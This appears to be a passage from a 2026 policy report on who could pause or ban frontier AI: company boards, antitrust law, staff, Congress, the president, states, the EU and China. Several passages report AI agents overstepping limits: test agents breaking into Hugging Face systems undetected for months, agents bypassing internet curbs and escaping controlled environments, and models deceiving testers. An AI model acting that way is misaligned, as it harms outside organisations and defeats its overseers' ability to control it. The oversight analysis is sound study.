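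Anthropic can therefore afford to pause for a year, though perhaps not for five. A pause would upset investors, and the share price might fall sharply. But public shareholders cannot remove the founders or the Trust, which is presumably part of why Anthropic designed its shares this way. According to NDTV Profit, Anthropic also warns investors in its prospectus that it may delay or abandon opportunities for its public mission. Anyone who bought shares after that warning would have weak grounds to complain about a pause.

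### Companies that did pause

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed parts of their work in 2026. In *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (August 2026), Axios reported that OpenAI had paused the reinforcement learning that prepares its latest models for release. The pause lasted two weeks. In reinforcement learning, a model improves by trial and reward. OpenAI said in *Path to Astra* (September 2026) that it had also kept its largest planned reinforcement learning run on hold until 28 August.

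A second pause followed in September. According to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (September 2026), OpenAI stopped training and testing its most capable models, and stopped running them with outside tools. It said it would resume training only when it was confident it had better safeguards. Days later, Reuters reported in *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (September 2026) that OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. The model had not reliably stayed within the limits testers gave it.

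Anthropic's pauses were narrower. The company said in *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) that it had halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and had suspended its riskier training exercises for several weeks.

These decisions disprove the simplest version of the companies' claim that they cannot stop. OpenAI gave up a planned product while its rivals were still selling theirs. The pauses are weaker evidence that a company would stop for long, because each followed an incident or a bad test result, and management set its scope and could end it. By late October, thezvi was already looking ahead to OpenAI's next models, numbered 6.2.

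Falling behind for a while also seems less disastrous than the companies fear. thezvi thinks Anthropic's models compared badly with its rivals' during the third quarter, and growth did slow, but revenue still rose by almost half in three months. But he also takes the prospectus to mean that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it can use AI to improve its own AI. If that is true, a company that paused at the wrong moment might never catch up. One quarter of sales figures can't show whether it would, because no company has yet won or lost a race to improve AI with AI.

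Anthropic once promised to pause if its safeguards were inadequate, but in February 2026 it removed that promise from its Responsible Scaling Policy, the document that sets out its safety rules. *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (Semafor, February 2026) reported that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A leader can slow down without giving up much, so the revised policy calls for restraint when it is easy. The old pledge was useful because it would have applied when rivals were close.

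On the day Anthropic listed, Amodei made a much broader promise. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* quotes him as saying Anthropic would pace its training and releases for "as long as is necessary" to be confident its systems were safe. He said it would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise is hard to reconcile with the February change, or with thezvi's conclusion that Anthropic won't slow the frontier on its own. Perhaps Amodei meant that the company would finish its safety checks before each release, even if it kept pace with its rivals overall. Only the company's board could hold him to the promise.

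### Slowing down together

In an essay on 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier", Amodei argued that the industry should slow down so that safety research could catch up. Moran (2026), in *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street*, quotes his view that even "an extra year or two" before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the danger, if researchers used the time well.

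He immediately committed Anthropic to one measure, giving outside evaluators permanent access like an employee's. The rest of his plan needed other companies and governments. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he thought that companies in democracies could slow down only so far, because they felt they had to stay ahead of China, and that stronger global agreements were unlikely.

Altman agreed and promised that OpenAI would also admit evaluators. Musk wrote "Dario is right", and Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, supported the direction but said the details still needed work. Zuckerberg was less convinced. *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (ETV Bharat, September 2026) reported that he pointed to Meta's delay of a model and implied that the industry as a whole did not need to slow down.

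Zuckerberg's reply is a fair challenge to the others, because a joint slowdown may be unnecessary if each company delays whatever it finds unsafe. But this works only if every company can recognise an unsafe model and will accept the losses from holding it back. The reply also doesn't address the problem in the two-developer example, where each side races because it expects the other to. Amodei's argument is stronger on this point, but would be more persuasive if Anthropic had said exactly how long it would wait, and for whom.

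American antitrust law makes a private agreement between AI companies difficult. The Sherman Act of 1890 prohibits agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Executives can go to prison for the most serious violations, and anyone harmed can sue for three times the damage. If OpenAI, Anthropic and Google agreed not to train larger models before 2028, they would be limiting what they offered customers, and courts are usually hostile to such limits, whatever the reason.

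Two older cases suggest how a court might respond if AI companies agreed to slow down. In 1969 the Justice Department accused the largest American carmakers of conspiring to delay pollution controls by agreeing not to compete in developing them. The companies settled without admitting it. Nine years later the Supreme Court considered an engineering society's rule that barred members from bidding against each other on price. The society said that low bids would lead to dangerous buildings, but the court rejected the argument that competition itself was dangerous. AI companies that defended a slowdown by saying that racing is unsafe would be making a similar argument.

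The analogy is imperfect because the carmakers allegedly held back a technology that protected the public, while the AI companies would be holding back one that might harm it. A narrower agreement, such as one to run the same safety tests before release, would have a better chance of surviving an antitrust challenge than a ban on larger models. Companies can ask the Justice Department in advance whether it would object to a plan, though its answer does not prevent private lawsuits.

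Antitrust law does not prevent a company from pausing alone, and it generally allows competitors to lobby together for a law that would bind all of them. Congress could also exempt a safety agreement. An executive can reasonably cite antitrust law as an obstacle to a private agreement to pause, but it is a poor reason to oppose legislation.

### What staff can do

OpenAI's employees showed in 2023 that they could defeat a board if almost all of them acted together. Anthropic also depends on a fairly small workforce. thezvi reports that it had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. A few hundred researchers could probably delay a training run by refusing to start it, because few people elsewhere have the same skills.

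A single researcher can do much less. Jacob Coxon worked for three years at OpenAI and Anthropic on pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a language model. He resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 and accused the industry of "gambling with our lives". Evan Hubinger, who leads a team that tests Anthropic's safety methods, stayed at the company but put the chance that AI kills everyone within a decade above 10 percent. According to Rosenbacke and colleagues, he also said the company had no plan yet for controlling superintelligence.

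Coxon's resignation attracted a lot of attention, and it was harder to dismiss because a current colleague shared some of his concerns. In a column for The Indian Express, Sharma and Monalisa argue that the public should not have to rely on employees speaking out to discover that something is wrong. An employee who resigns also loses influence inside the company. Coxon can no longer refuse an assignment at Anthropic or object in a meeting, and the company can replace him with someone less worried.

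A staff letter is more useful if its signatories are prepared to act together. The 2026 staff letter "Pacing the Frontier" can show managers what their employees think, but it would need a threat like the one OpenAI's employees made in 2023 to compel a company to slow down.

Money makes such a threat less likely. In 2023 OpenAI's employees stood to gain financially from bringing Altman back and saving the share sale. Many Anthropic employees now own valuable shares, and a strike against a new model would reduce their value. The Tech Portal says they cannot sell most of these shares for up to 180 days after the listing. Some have pledged much of their wealth to charity, so their motives may be less selfish, but the charities would also receive less if the share price fell. Staff therefore seem more likely to force a company to keep going than to stop.

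### Noticing trouble in time

Authority is little use to managers who don't know that anything is wrong. In July 2026 OpenAI discovered that AI agents in its tests had broken into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Rosenbacke and colleagues report that engineers had noticed some unauthorised internet traffic in May, but nobody understood its wider significance until an audit in July. OpenAI's managers had the authority and the means to stop the tests at any time during those two months, but they lacked the information.

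Anthropic had the same weakness. After OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic searched about 141,000 records of its own tests and found three incidents, and later a fourth, in which its models had gained unauthorised access to real organisations. It had missed them at the time. If the developers miss such events, a director who meets colleagues a few times a year has little chance of noticing them.

Rosenbacke and colleagues' three questions for AI companies are:

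- Who inside the company can say no, and who answers for saying yes?
- Who outside the company checks the decision, and what can they do if they disagree?
- What happens when AI builds AI faster than anyone can check it?

An acceptable answer has to name a person and a date, include a number that others can verify, and describe a power to stop work that someone has used or tested while outsiders observed. A company that has never stopped anything should say so. This standard is sensible because many of the powers in the table above exist only on paper. For example, nobody outside OpenAI knows whether its safety committee would halt a profitable release.

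The paper recommends a measure for each question. Before acting on any important decision, a company would record who made it and who objected. An outside supervisor would work inside the company with the power to stop certain actions, such as a training run above a stated size. The company would publish how long it took to build each new system and how long independent reviewers took to check it. If checking regularly took longer, the company might be training its next system before anyone understood the last one.

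The supervisor would be a bigger change than the evaluators Amodei and Altman have promised to let in. Banks have long had supervisors who can order them to act and whom they don't pay directly. An evaluator who can only write a report is more like an auditor. Rosenbacke and colleagues would pay supervisors from a fund that all the companies contribute to, so that no company could punish its own supervisor by withholding money. They cite the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed twice, killing 346 people, after the regulator had let Boeing check its own aircraft.

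The paper acknowledges the gaps in its plan. A company could begin publishing its decisions on its own, but publication doesn't stop anyone. The supervisor's power would come from a contract, and a company facing a stop on years of work could withdraw from it or move the work abroad. The paper suggests that the stops take effect only after enough companies have joined, so that the first to sign aren't penalised. That would also make the contract an agreement between competitors about when they may train, which brings back the antitrust problem.

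A supervisor would also depend on the company for information and expertise, and might later want a job there. The plan would work only if engineers were able to shut the system down, since otherwise no supervisor could stop it.

Even the first step would help a government that later wanted to enforce a ban, because officials would know who could cancel a training run and whom to hold responsible if it continued. But Rosenbacke and colleagues accept that a contract will bind only willing parties, and that lasting control requires licences, compulsory reports and penalties, which companies cannot impose on one another.

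## What governments can order, and who can block it

A government, unlike an AI company, can impose the same rule on every developer in its territory. How easily it can do so depends partly on how many people have to agree. In *Veto Players* (2002), the political scientist George Tsebelis argued that policy is harder to change when more veto players must agree, when they want very different things, and when the members of each one stick together, because a united party has no dissenters for the other side to win over. A second legislative chamber that wants the same things as the first adds no obstacle.

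For example, suppose AI policy runs on a scale from 0 (no limits) to 10 (a total ban), and current policy is at 2. The House of Representatives wants 7, the Senate 5 and the president 1. Each accepts a change only if it brings policy closer to what they want. The House would therefore accept anything above 2, the Senate anything between 2 and 8, and the president only something between 0 and 2. No new policy is acceptable to all three, so policy stays at 2 although both houses want much stricter rules.

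Now suppose a new president prefers 4 and so will accept anything between 2 and 6. The president and both houses can agree on 5. If the next president prefers 1 and wants to repeal the law, both houses will refuse, and policy will stay at 5. Having many veto players makes a ban hard to pass and, once passed, hard to repeal.

A law can stay in force without anyone enforcing it, though. The United States banned the sale of alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1920. Only another amendment could lift the ban, and that didn't happen until 1933. But New York State repealed its own enforcement law in 1923 and left enforcement to a small federal force, which could not close the thousands of illegal bars in New York City.

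### The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act

Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it on 23 September as S. 5493 in the Senate and H.R. 10538 in the House. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) describes Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban on superintelligence.

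The bill would permanently ban anyone from building or deploying artificial superintelligence, Stan (2026) explains in *Sanders superintelligence ban would pause AI and jail violators*. It would also immediately pause work on "advanced" AI, meaning systems trained with 10²⁵ or more operations, until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had set clear rules. After that, any company that wanted to build or sell advanced AI would need a charter from the department.

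Companies would also have to send the department their plans before development and get its approval before releasing a system to the public, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Officials could then act earlier than China's did with He Jiankui, but only against developers who filed honest plans. The department would still need a way to find the others.

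Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* reports that company decision-makers and other people who recklessly broke the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and that the government could seize assets linked to the violation. The department could order a company to disconnect a dangerous system from the internet or disable it. The sponsors also want a "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* describes as a legal action that forces a company to dissolve and permanently stop doing business.

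In the two-developer example, a fine has to exceed what a company gains by racing, and a company worth two trillion dollars might pay almost any fine. The threat of prison helps with this problem because the chief executive would have to serve the sentence personally. The department would still have to catch offenders often enough for them to take the threat seriously.

Some AI company staff support the bill. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Swante Scholz, a Google DeepMind software engineer speaking only for himself, who thinks the current path will most likely lead to "an existential catastrophe for humanity". Others who worry about the risk think the bill goes too far. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the Alliance for Secure AI, told Roll Call that the sponsors deserved credit but that he wanted "a more measured approach".

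Opponents such as Daniel Castro, president of the Washington think tank ITIF, argue that the country would lose the benefits of more capable AI, which could speed up medical research, raise productivity and lower costs for families (ITIF, 2026). This is a stronger argument against the pause than against the ban. A ban on systems that could overthrow governments would still allow much medical AI, and Casar himself hopes for medical breakthroughs. The pause would stop useful systems along with dangerous ones until a department was set up.

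The previous test of the companies' sincerity was how they would respond to a bill that also bound their rivals. Casar told Roll Call that some people in the industry object to a compulsory American pause without an international agreement. That objection is consistent for an executive who worries mainly about China, but less convincing from one who complains of pressure from other American companies, because the bill would remove that pressure.

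### Would today's models be illegal?

The answer depends on a few words in the definition of superintelligence, which the sponsors have described in different ways. *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, Sanders and Casar's summary from early September, included any system that could "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Their later press release, reprinted in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*, describes an AI that "exceeds" human performance across "most domains". Stan's account of the bill's text matches the later version.

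This change matters for models that already exist. OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on the day Sanders announced the bill. Axios reports that the company's president, Greg Brockman, said Astra could be powerful enough to qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that equals people at most intellectual work. If he is right, Astra would meet the definition in the early summary because it would match human performance. It would meet the later definition only if it was also better than people in most domains.

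Even then, a court would have to decide which people to compare a model with. Current models write computer code and translate between dozens of languages better than most adults, but most adults don't do either for a living. A prosecutor could argue that the best existing models already qualify if the standard is the average person, but this would be much harder to argue if the standard is the best human expert in each field. Somebody must also decide what counts as a domain. A model might beat people in 70 of 100 school and university subjects, but in only 20 of 100 jobs that require months of planning and work with colleagues.

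American courts can strike down a criminal law that is too vague for people to know what it forbids. A defendant facing 20 years in prison would surely make that argument, so the department would need to turn the definition into a list of tests with pass marks.

The second part of the definition covers a system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity. Today's models probably fall outside it. In 2026 some of them broke into the computers of real organisations, which is alarming but far short of disempowering humanity. The early summary was broader here too, since it mentioned "undermining" the US government as well as overthrowing it. A model that helped steal government secrets might have qualified. As with Leahy and Alfour's definition, inspectors could not test for the full ability.

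For that reason, the bill's provision on warning signs may be its most important. Roll Call reports that the bill would also ban AI systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics", such as the ability to help design biological weapons, deceive humans or modify their own functions. Researchers have already seen models deceive people in tests, so the provision, read broadly, could cover systems that people use every day, unless the department set a minimum level of ability. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* adds that Casar wants to stop recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI without human input.

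The compute threshold is much clearer. Training a model with 200 billion parameters on 10 trillion tokens takes about 1.2 × 10²⁵ operations, which is above the threshold. Outside researchers estimate that OpenAI used roughly twice the threshold to train GPT-4, which it released in 2023. The pause would therefore prevent companies from training new models on GPT-4's scale.

Other lawmakers have chosen a higher threshold. The bill in AGORA's *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (2025) would set up federal testing for systems trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, ten times the Sanders threshold, and let a cabinet secretary propose a new definition later. Being able to change the threshold is useful as training methods improve, but it also gives companies an official to lobby.

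### Counting the votes

Committee chairs can use their agenda power to stop most bills in Congress without a vote. Tom's Guide describes the Sanders bill as still in committee. If it hasn't become law when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its sponsors would have to introduce it again.

| Stage | Support the bill needs | How opponents can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Committee | Usually the chair's agreement | The chair never schedules a vote |
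| House | A majority, or 218 if all 435 members vote | Party leaders keep it off the floor, or members vote it down |
| Senate | 60 of 100 members to end debate, then a majority | 41 senators refuse to end debate |
| President | A signature | A veto |
| Override of a veto | Two-thirds of each house, or 290 and 67 if everyone votes | 146 representatives or 34 senators vote no |

House members can bypass a committee if 218 of them sign a petition to bring a bill to the floor. A majority of senators could abolish the Senate's 60-vote requirement, known as cloture, but both parties have so far kept it for ordinary bills because each expects to be in the minority again.

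A presidential veto is harder to avoid. At the United Nations in September, Donald Trump said of superintelligence that "we're going to encourage it, not rein it in", Common Dreams reports. He seems to have meant AI in general, because he has told his administration to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence". Even so, he is very unlikely to sign a ban, and Congress has overridden fewer than one in ten regular vetoes in American history.

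Before the November 2026 elections, Republicans held 53 Senate seats, while Democrats and the two independents who sit with them, including Sanders, held 47. If those 47 voted together, they would need 13 more votes to end debate and 20 more to override a veto. Only 35 of the 100 seats were up for election in November, and no party has held two-thirds of the Senate since 1967, so a ban needs Republican votes even after a very good election for Democrats. If Democrats had 51 senators and 230 representatives, all in favour, they would still need nine Republican senators to end debate, and 16 Republican senators and 60 Republican representatives to override a veto.

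The sponsors want Democrats to make the bill a top priority if they win both houses, but control of Congress would mostly give them hearings and a House floor vote. That would still be useful, because members would have to take a public position. ExecutiveGov's *Sanders, Casar Propose Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act* reports that ten House members from both parties asked their leaders in September to speed up pending AI oversight bills, after AI agents escaped from controlled environments. This is a more promising sign of Republican interest, though those bills are much milder than a ban.

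Congress sometimes avoids a veto by attaching a measure to a spending bill that the president needs. It blocks trials of gene-edited embryos this way, and the method works because those trials need federal permission. It would do little to stop AI development, because American companies don't need permission to train a model.

If the Act did pass over Trump's veto, he would have a lot of influence over the pause. He could quickly nominate a department head who wanted weak rules and was willing to end it. The pause would continue if he left the department half empty, or if a hostile Senate refused to confirm anyone. Companies, which don't usually lobby for stronger regulators, would then be lobbying for this one to start work.

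### What a president could order alone

A president who wanted to stop AI development could use some existing powers without waiting for Congress, but none of them clearly permits a ban.

| Power | What a president could do with it | Where it stops |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency economic powers | Block a developer's dealings with foreign investors, customers or suppliers | The threat must come largely from outside the country |
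| Defense Production Act | Demand information, put defence orders first and perhaps redirect computing power | Congress designed it to secure supplies for national defence |
| Export controls | Stop companies from sending chips or model weights abroad | Training at home stays lawful |
| Procurement | Refuse to buy from a developer, or attach conditions to contracts | The developer can sell to other customers |

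The emergency powers come mainly from a 1977 law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, that presidents use for sanctions. Trump also used it to impose tariffs, until the Supreme Court ruled in February 2026 that it didn't authorise them. A president who used the same law to close domestic laboratories could expect a similar court challenge.

In October 2023, President Joe Biden issued an executive order that used the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law, to require companies to tell the government when they trained models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. If a future president restored the reporting duty, officials would at least know about large training runs before they finished, which any ban would need.

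The main limit on a president acting without Congress comes from *Youngstown Sheet & Tube Co. v. Sawyer*. In April 1952, during the Korean War, President Harry Truman expected a strike to cut off steel for weapons, so he ordered his commerce secretary, Charles Sawyer, to take over most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled six to three that Truman had no power to do so, because no law authorised the seizure and the Constitution gives lawmaking to Congress. Truman returned the mills, and the workers went on strike.

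Justice Robert Jackson agreed with the result and explained how courts should judge such orders. A president's power is strongest when Congress has authorised the action. When Congress has been silent, the president acts in what Jackson called a "zone of twilight", and whether the order is lawful depends on the circumstances. A president's power is weakest when he or she acts against the wishes of Congress. Truman was in that position because Congress had considered in 1947 whether to give presidents the power to seize factories and decided against it.

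A presidential ban on training large models would probably begin in what Justice Jackson called the "twilight zone", where Congress has neither granted nor denied the president the power to act. Courts would be more likely to block the ban if Congress had recently voted down a similar one, so a failed bill could leave a president who supports a ban worse off than no bill. A narrower order would have a better chance, such as one that cites a specific national security law to stop one training run for 30 days after a serious accident.

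A president with doubtful authority can act until a court intervenes. Truman's government kept the steel mills for nearly eight weeks before the Supreme Court ruled. A judge could suspend an order halting AI work much sooner, perhaps within days. Even a short halt might matter if engineers had just found something dangerous, but such an order could not serve as a permanent ban.

### What Trump has chosen

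Trump has mostly asked AI developers to cooperate. In June 2026 he signed an executive order that set up a voluntary process for developers to share their most capable models with the government before release, according to ExecutiveGov. A company that declined would not be breaking the law.

On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (September 2026) that the accord covers internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. Trump called it morally binding, but nobody can enforce it in court. The auditor could still help, for instance by noticing an intrusion like the one OpenAI's engineers failed to understand for two months, but the accord doesn't give it the power to stop the work.

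Five days later Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, his director of national intelligence. Clayton was a corporate lawyer, ran the federal agency that regulates the stock market, and later was the chief federal prosecutor in Manhattan. Financial Express' *Who is Jay Clayton?* notes that he has never been an AI researcher or technology executive. The other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, and Scott Kupor, who manages the federal workforce. Republic World's *After White House Meet With AI CEOs, Trump Taps Jay Clayton* reports that the group answers to Trump and his chief of staff, Susie Wiles.

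When Trump first mentioned the idea for the Super Intelligence Force in September, he compared it with the Space Force, a branch of the armed services with thousands of personnel (Népszava, *Trump megnevezte a Fehér Ház AI-főnökét*). So far it looks more like a committee. Under its charter, it is to review the risks, look at how the government learns about hacks and other incidents, and recommend improvements "under existing authorities" (Cybernews, *Trump announces “Super Intelligence Force” to ensure America dominates in AI*). It also has to consult widely, and will contact religious organisations and consumers, among others (Fortune, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*, 2026).

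Clayton has 120 days to report. If the period began with the announcement on 4 October, the report is due at the start of February 2027. The Force has no power to order a company to stop anything, but some of its members have powers in their own jobs. Ferguson's commission, for example, can sue a company that deceives customers about safety.

Clayton told The Wall Street Journal that "the risk of not being first is high", and Népszava reports that in a CNBC interview he rejected halting AI development as a strategy for the country. The Force might still recommend compulsory incident reports, which would give officials some of the information they would need for a later ban.

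### When the Pentagon tried to compel Anthropic

In 2026, the federal government tried to force Anthropic to allow more military uses of its AI model, Claude. Anthropic had a Pentagon contract worth up to $200 million, but it would not let the military use Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for weapons that select and attack targets without human control. The Pentagon wanted permission for every lawful use.

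In February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth threatened to use the Defense Production Act to obtain Claude without those limits, and to label Anthropic a risk to the military supply chain. Dario Amodei refused, pointing out that the threats contradicted each other because one implied Claude was essential to national security and the other implied it was a danger. On 27 February, Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the label, which could also affect other companies that sell to the military. That day, OpenAI agreed to supply the Pentagon's classified networks.

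Anthropic sued, and in March Rita Lin, a federal judge in San Francisco, temporarily blocked the measures. She found that the government had probably punished the company for criticising it in public. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. These early rulings concerned the government's reasons and legal procedures more than its right to choose its suppliers.

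The dispute shows how little a large customer can compel. The Pentagon could replace Anthropic within hours, but it didn't get Anthropic to accept its terms in February, so by Dahl's subtraction it had little power over that decision. Losing government business did not cripple Anthropic, which investors valued at about two trillion dollars less than nine months later. A president who tried to stop AI development by refusing to buy from developers would probably achieve even less, because developers earn far more from private customers.

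Hegseth never carried out his threat to use the Defense Production Act, so no court decided whether the Act can force a company to supply a model on the government's terms. If Congress passed a criminal ban, Anthropic could argue that it was unconstitutional, but couldn't walk away from it as it could from a contract.

### American states

American states don't need the president's agreement to pass laws. Since January 2026, California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, has required large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents. Its attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation, which is a small sum for these companies, but the reports have some value.

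A state such as California could try to go further and ban large training runs on its territory. Companies could then train their models in Texas or Arizona and keep their offices in San Francisco. A ban on selling such models to Californians would be harder to avoid, because few companies want to lose the country's largest state market. But courts might strike down a sales ban if they thought it placed too heavy a burden on trade between states.

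Congress can also override, or preempt, state laws. LegisLetter's *H.R. 5388* describes a Republican bill that would block many state and local AI rules for five years. The bill had no cosponsors and had gone no further than a subcommittee. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year block on state AI rules from a budget bill. The veto players who make a national ban unlikely have so far also protected state laws. In December 2025 Trump ordered the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but a president cannot cancel them by executive order.

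Some Republicans want a federal framework instead. A discussion draft from Representative Jay Obernolte of California defines terms such as "catastrophic risk", "frontier developer" and "independent verification organization", according to his office's *Section-by-Section Summary Great American Artificial Intelligence Act (Discussion Draft)*. One definition concerns acceptable levels of risk mitigation, which suggests that development would continue under supervision. Such a law might pass more easily than the Sanders bill and would create some of the same means of inspection.

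### Brussels and Beijing

The European Commission has stronger legal powers over released models than any American agency. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, so its provider has extra duties to test it and report serious incidents. The Commission has been able to enforce those duties since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents and evaluate a model itself. It can also order a company to reduce a serious risk, restrict a model in Europe, or withdraw it from the market. Fines can reach 3 percent of worldwide annual sales, or $1.8 billion for a company with sales of $60 billion.

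These powers apply to models that companies put on the European market. A company that trained a dangerous system in Texas and used it there only to improve its own products could fall outside the Commission's powers. Most companies would still worry about losing European customers, and many adopt one set of safety procedures worldwide because it is cheaper than running two. To ban superintelligence outright, the EU would need a new law, which requires a proposal from the Commission, a majority in the European Parliament and usually the support of at least 15 of the 27 member states, representing at least 65 percent of the EU's population.

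China has fewer people and institutions that can block government orders, as the case of the payments company Ant Group illustrates. Ant planned to raise more than $34 billion by listing its shares in Shanghai and Hong Kong on 5 November 2020, in what would have been the largest initial public offering in history. On 24 October its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised China's financial regulators. They summoned him on 2 November, and the Shanghai exchange suspended the listing the next day. The authorities then made Ant reorganise much of its business, and Ma gave up control of the company in 2023.

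The government suspended the share sale ten days after the speech without passing a new law, and neither investors nor a court could block the suspension. An American president would have struggled to halt a share sale over a founder's offensive speech. China's leaders could probably stop a Chinese company from training a model as quickly as they suspended the sale.

But Ant was an easy target because the sale had a public date and needed approval from a state-controlled exchange. To enforce a ban on AI development, officials would have to watch many companies, universities and local governments that compete to attract the industry. China's laws did not stop He Jiankui from editing embryos. The Soviet case shows that a government with few veto players can break its own promises in secret. Such a government can also reverse a ban as easily as it imposed one, which makes its commitment less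 reassuring to foreigners. By Tsebelis's reasoning, an American ban would be harder both to impose and to reverse.

### Legal power, staff and willingness

The US Congress has ample legal power to ban a kind of AI. The Constitution lets it regulate commerce between states, and courts have long allowed governments to prohibit a harmful product without paying the businesses that made it. In 1887 the Supreme Court upheld Kansas's ban on alcohol, rejecting a challenge from a brewer whose property had lost most of its value. A well-drafted ban on AI would probably survive too, although companies would argue that parts of it restricted free speech. The president has much less power alone. The states and the European Commission have enough to punish companies or exclude their products from a market.

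A more immediate problem is that new agencies take time to build, and the Sanders bill would pause development until a department existed. Congress created the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau in July 2010, and it opened a year later with many employees from existing agencies. Senate Republicans refused to confirm any director until the law changed. Because the bureau could not use some of its powers without one, President Barack Obama installed a director in January 2012 while he considered the Senate to be in recess. An AI department would face the same politics and have to hire engineers whom private companies pay many times a government salary.

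A later government can also reduce an agency's capacity without repealing the law behind it. In 2025 the Trump administration tried to dismiss most of the consumer bureau's staff, and only the courts slowed it down. The same could happen to AI inspectors within months of a change of president. Sanders and Casar could make this harder by funding the department through fees on AI companies, much as drug companies pay for part of the Food and Drug Administration's work. The department would then depend less on annual budgets.

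Willingness is the scarcest of the three in Washington, but it can change the fastest. Germany's government turned against nuclear power within days of the Fukushima accident, and a similar shock could persuade an American president to support a ban. The president could stop federal purchases of AI the same day, but would still need Congress to pass the law and many months to hire people to enforce it.

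## What voters, public opinion and political money can change

Politicians may become willing to restrict a technology because voters demand it, but voters pay attention to only a few issues at a time. Pepper Culpepper based his theory of business power on this limited attention.

### Quiet and noisy politics

Culpepper's *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) compares how France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan regulated hostile takeovers, in which one company buys another against its managers' wishes. In all four countries, the managers of large firms got the rules they preferred, often against strong political opposition. Culpepper argues that this happened because few voters cared. Legislators and journalists deferred to managers' expertise, and managers often sat on the committees that wrote the rules. He calls this quiet politics, and thinks managers' influence came from these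 advantages rather than from campaign donations.

*Quiet politics* (2011), a review of Culpepper's book, describes one of his Dutch cases. In 1997 the Peters Committee had to write a voluntary code for how companies should govern themselves. A former chief executive chaired it, and listed companies, pension funds and the Amsterdam stock exchange had seats, but unions did not. Companies mostly ignored its forty recommendations. Many scholars regard the committee as a failure of self-regulation, but Culpepper points out that managers kept their defences against takeovers, which was what they most wanted. The White House accord that six technology companies signed in September 2026 is also voluntary, though it is too early to say whether the companies will ignore it.

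Executive pay attracts more public attention, because most people have an opinion about it. Culpepper (2021) notes in *Quiet Politics in Tumultuous Times* that Swiss business was united on the issue and still lost a popular vote. This fits the rule in Culpepper's *Business Power and Democratic Politics* (2010) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up", where salience means how much an issue matters to the average voter compared with other issues. But the rule has exceptions. When the Swiss voted on an inheritance tax, business associations helped turn opinion against it by arguing that it would destroy small and medium-sized firms.

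By that measure AI is only partly noisy. Culpepper, who was running a survey on the subject in June 2026, said "boy, do people hate data centers" in *Pepper Culpepper Says Good Populism Can Save Democracy* (Kempf, 2026). The rules for training AI models get much less attention. A law's threshold, such as 10²⁵ or 10²⁶ operations, would determine which companies it covers, but few voters will ever hear of either number. AI companies could therefore do well when officials write the details, even if they lose the public argument.

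### What the polls ask

Most Americans want AI to develop more slowly, but the size of the majority depends on the question. The Associated Press and the research centre NORC asked about the speed of AI development (Los Angeles Times, *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds*, 2026). Gallup asked about safety rules (Gold, *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*, 2025). The progressive firm Data for Progress asked about the Sanders and Casar bill to pause AI (Common Dreams, *68% of US Voters Back Sanders/Casar Bill for AI Pause*). The research company Public First made people in six countries choose between pausing and continuing (Irtafax, *Розвиток ШІ хочуть пригальмувати*, 2026). In an older poll for the AI Policy Institute, a think tank, YouGov asked about superintelligence (Vox, *AI that’s smarter than humans?*).

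| Pollster | Sample and date | What people considered | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | US adults, published October 2026 | Whether AI is developing "too fast", "about right" or "too slow" | 64%, 27% and 8% |
| Gallup | US adults, September 2025 | Whether government should "maintain rules for AI safety and data security", even if AI develops "more slowly" | 80% agreed |
| Data for Progress | Over 1,300 likely US voters, published September 2026 | A temporary pause on advanced AI and a permanent ban on superintelligence | 68% for, 25% against |
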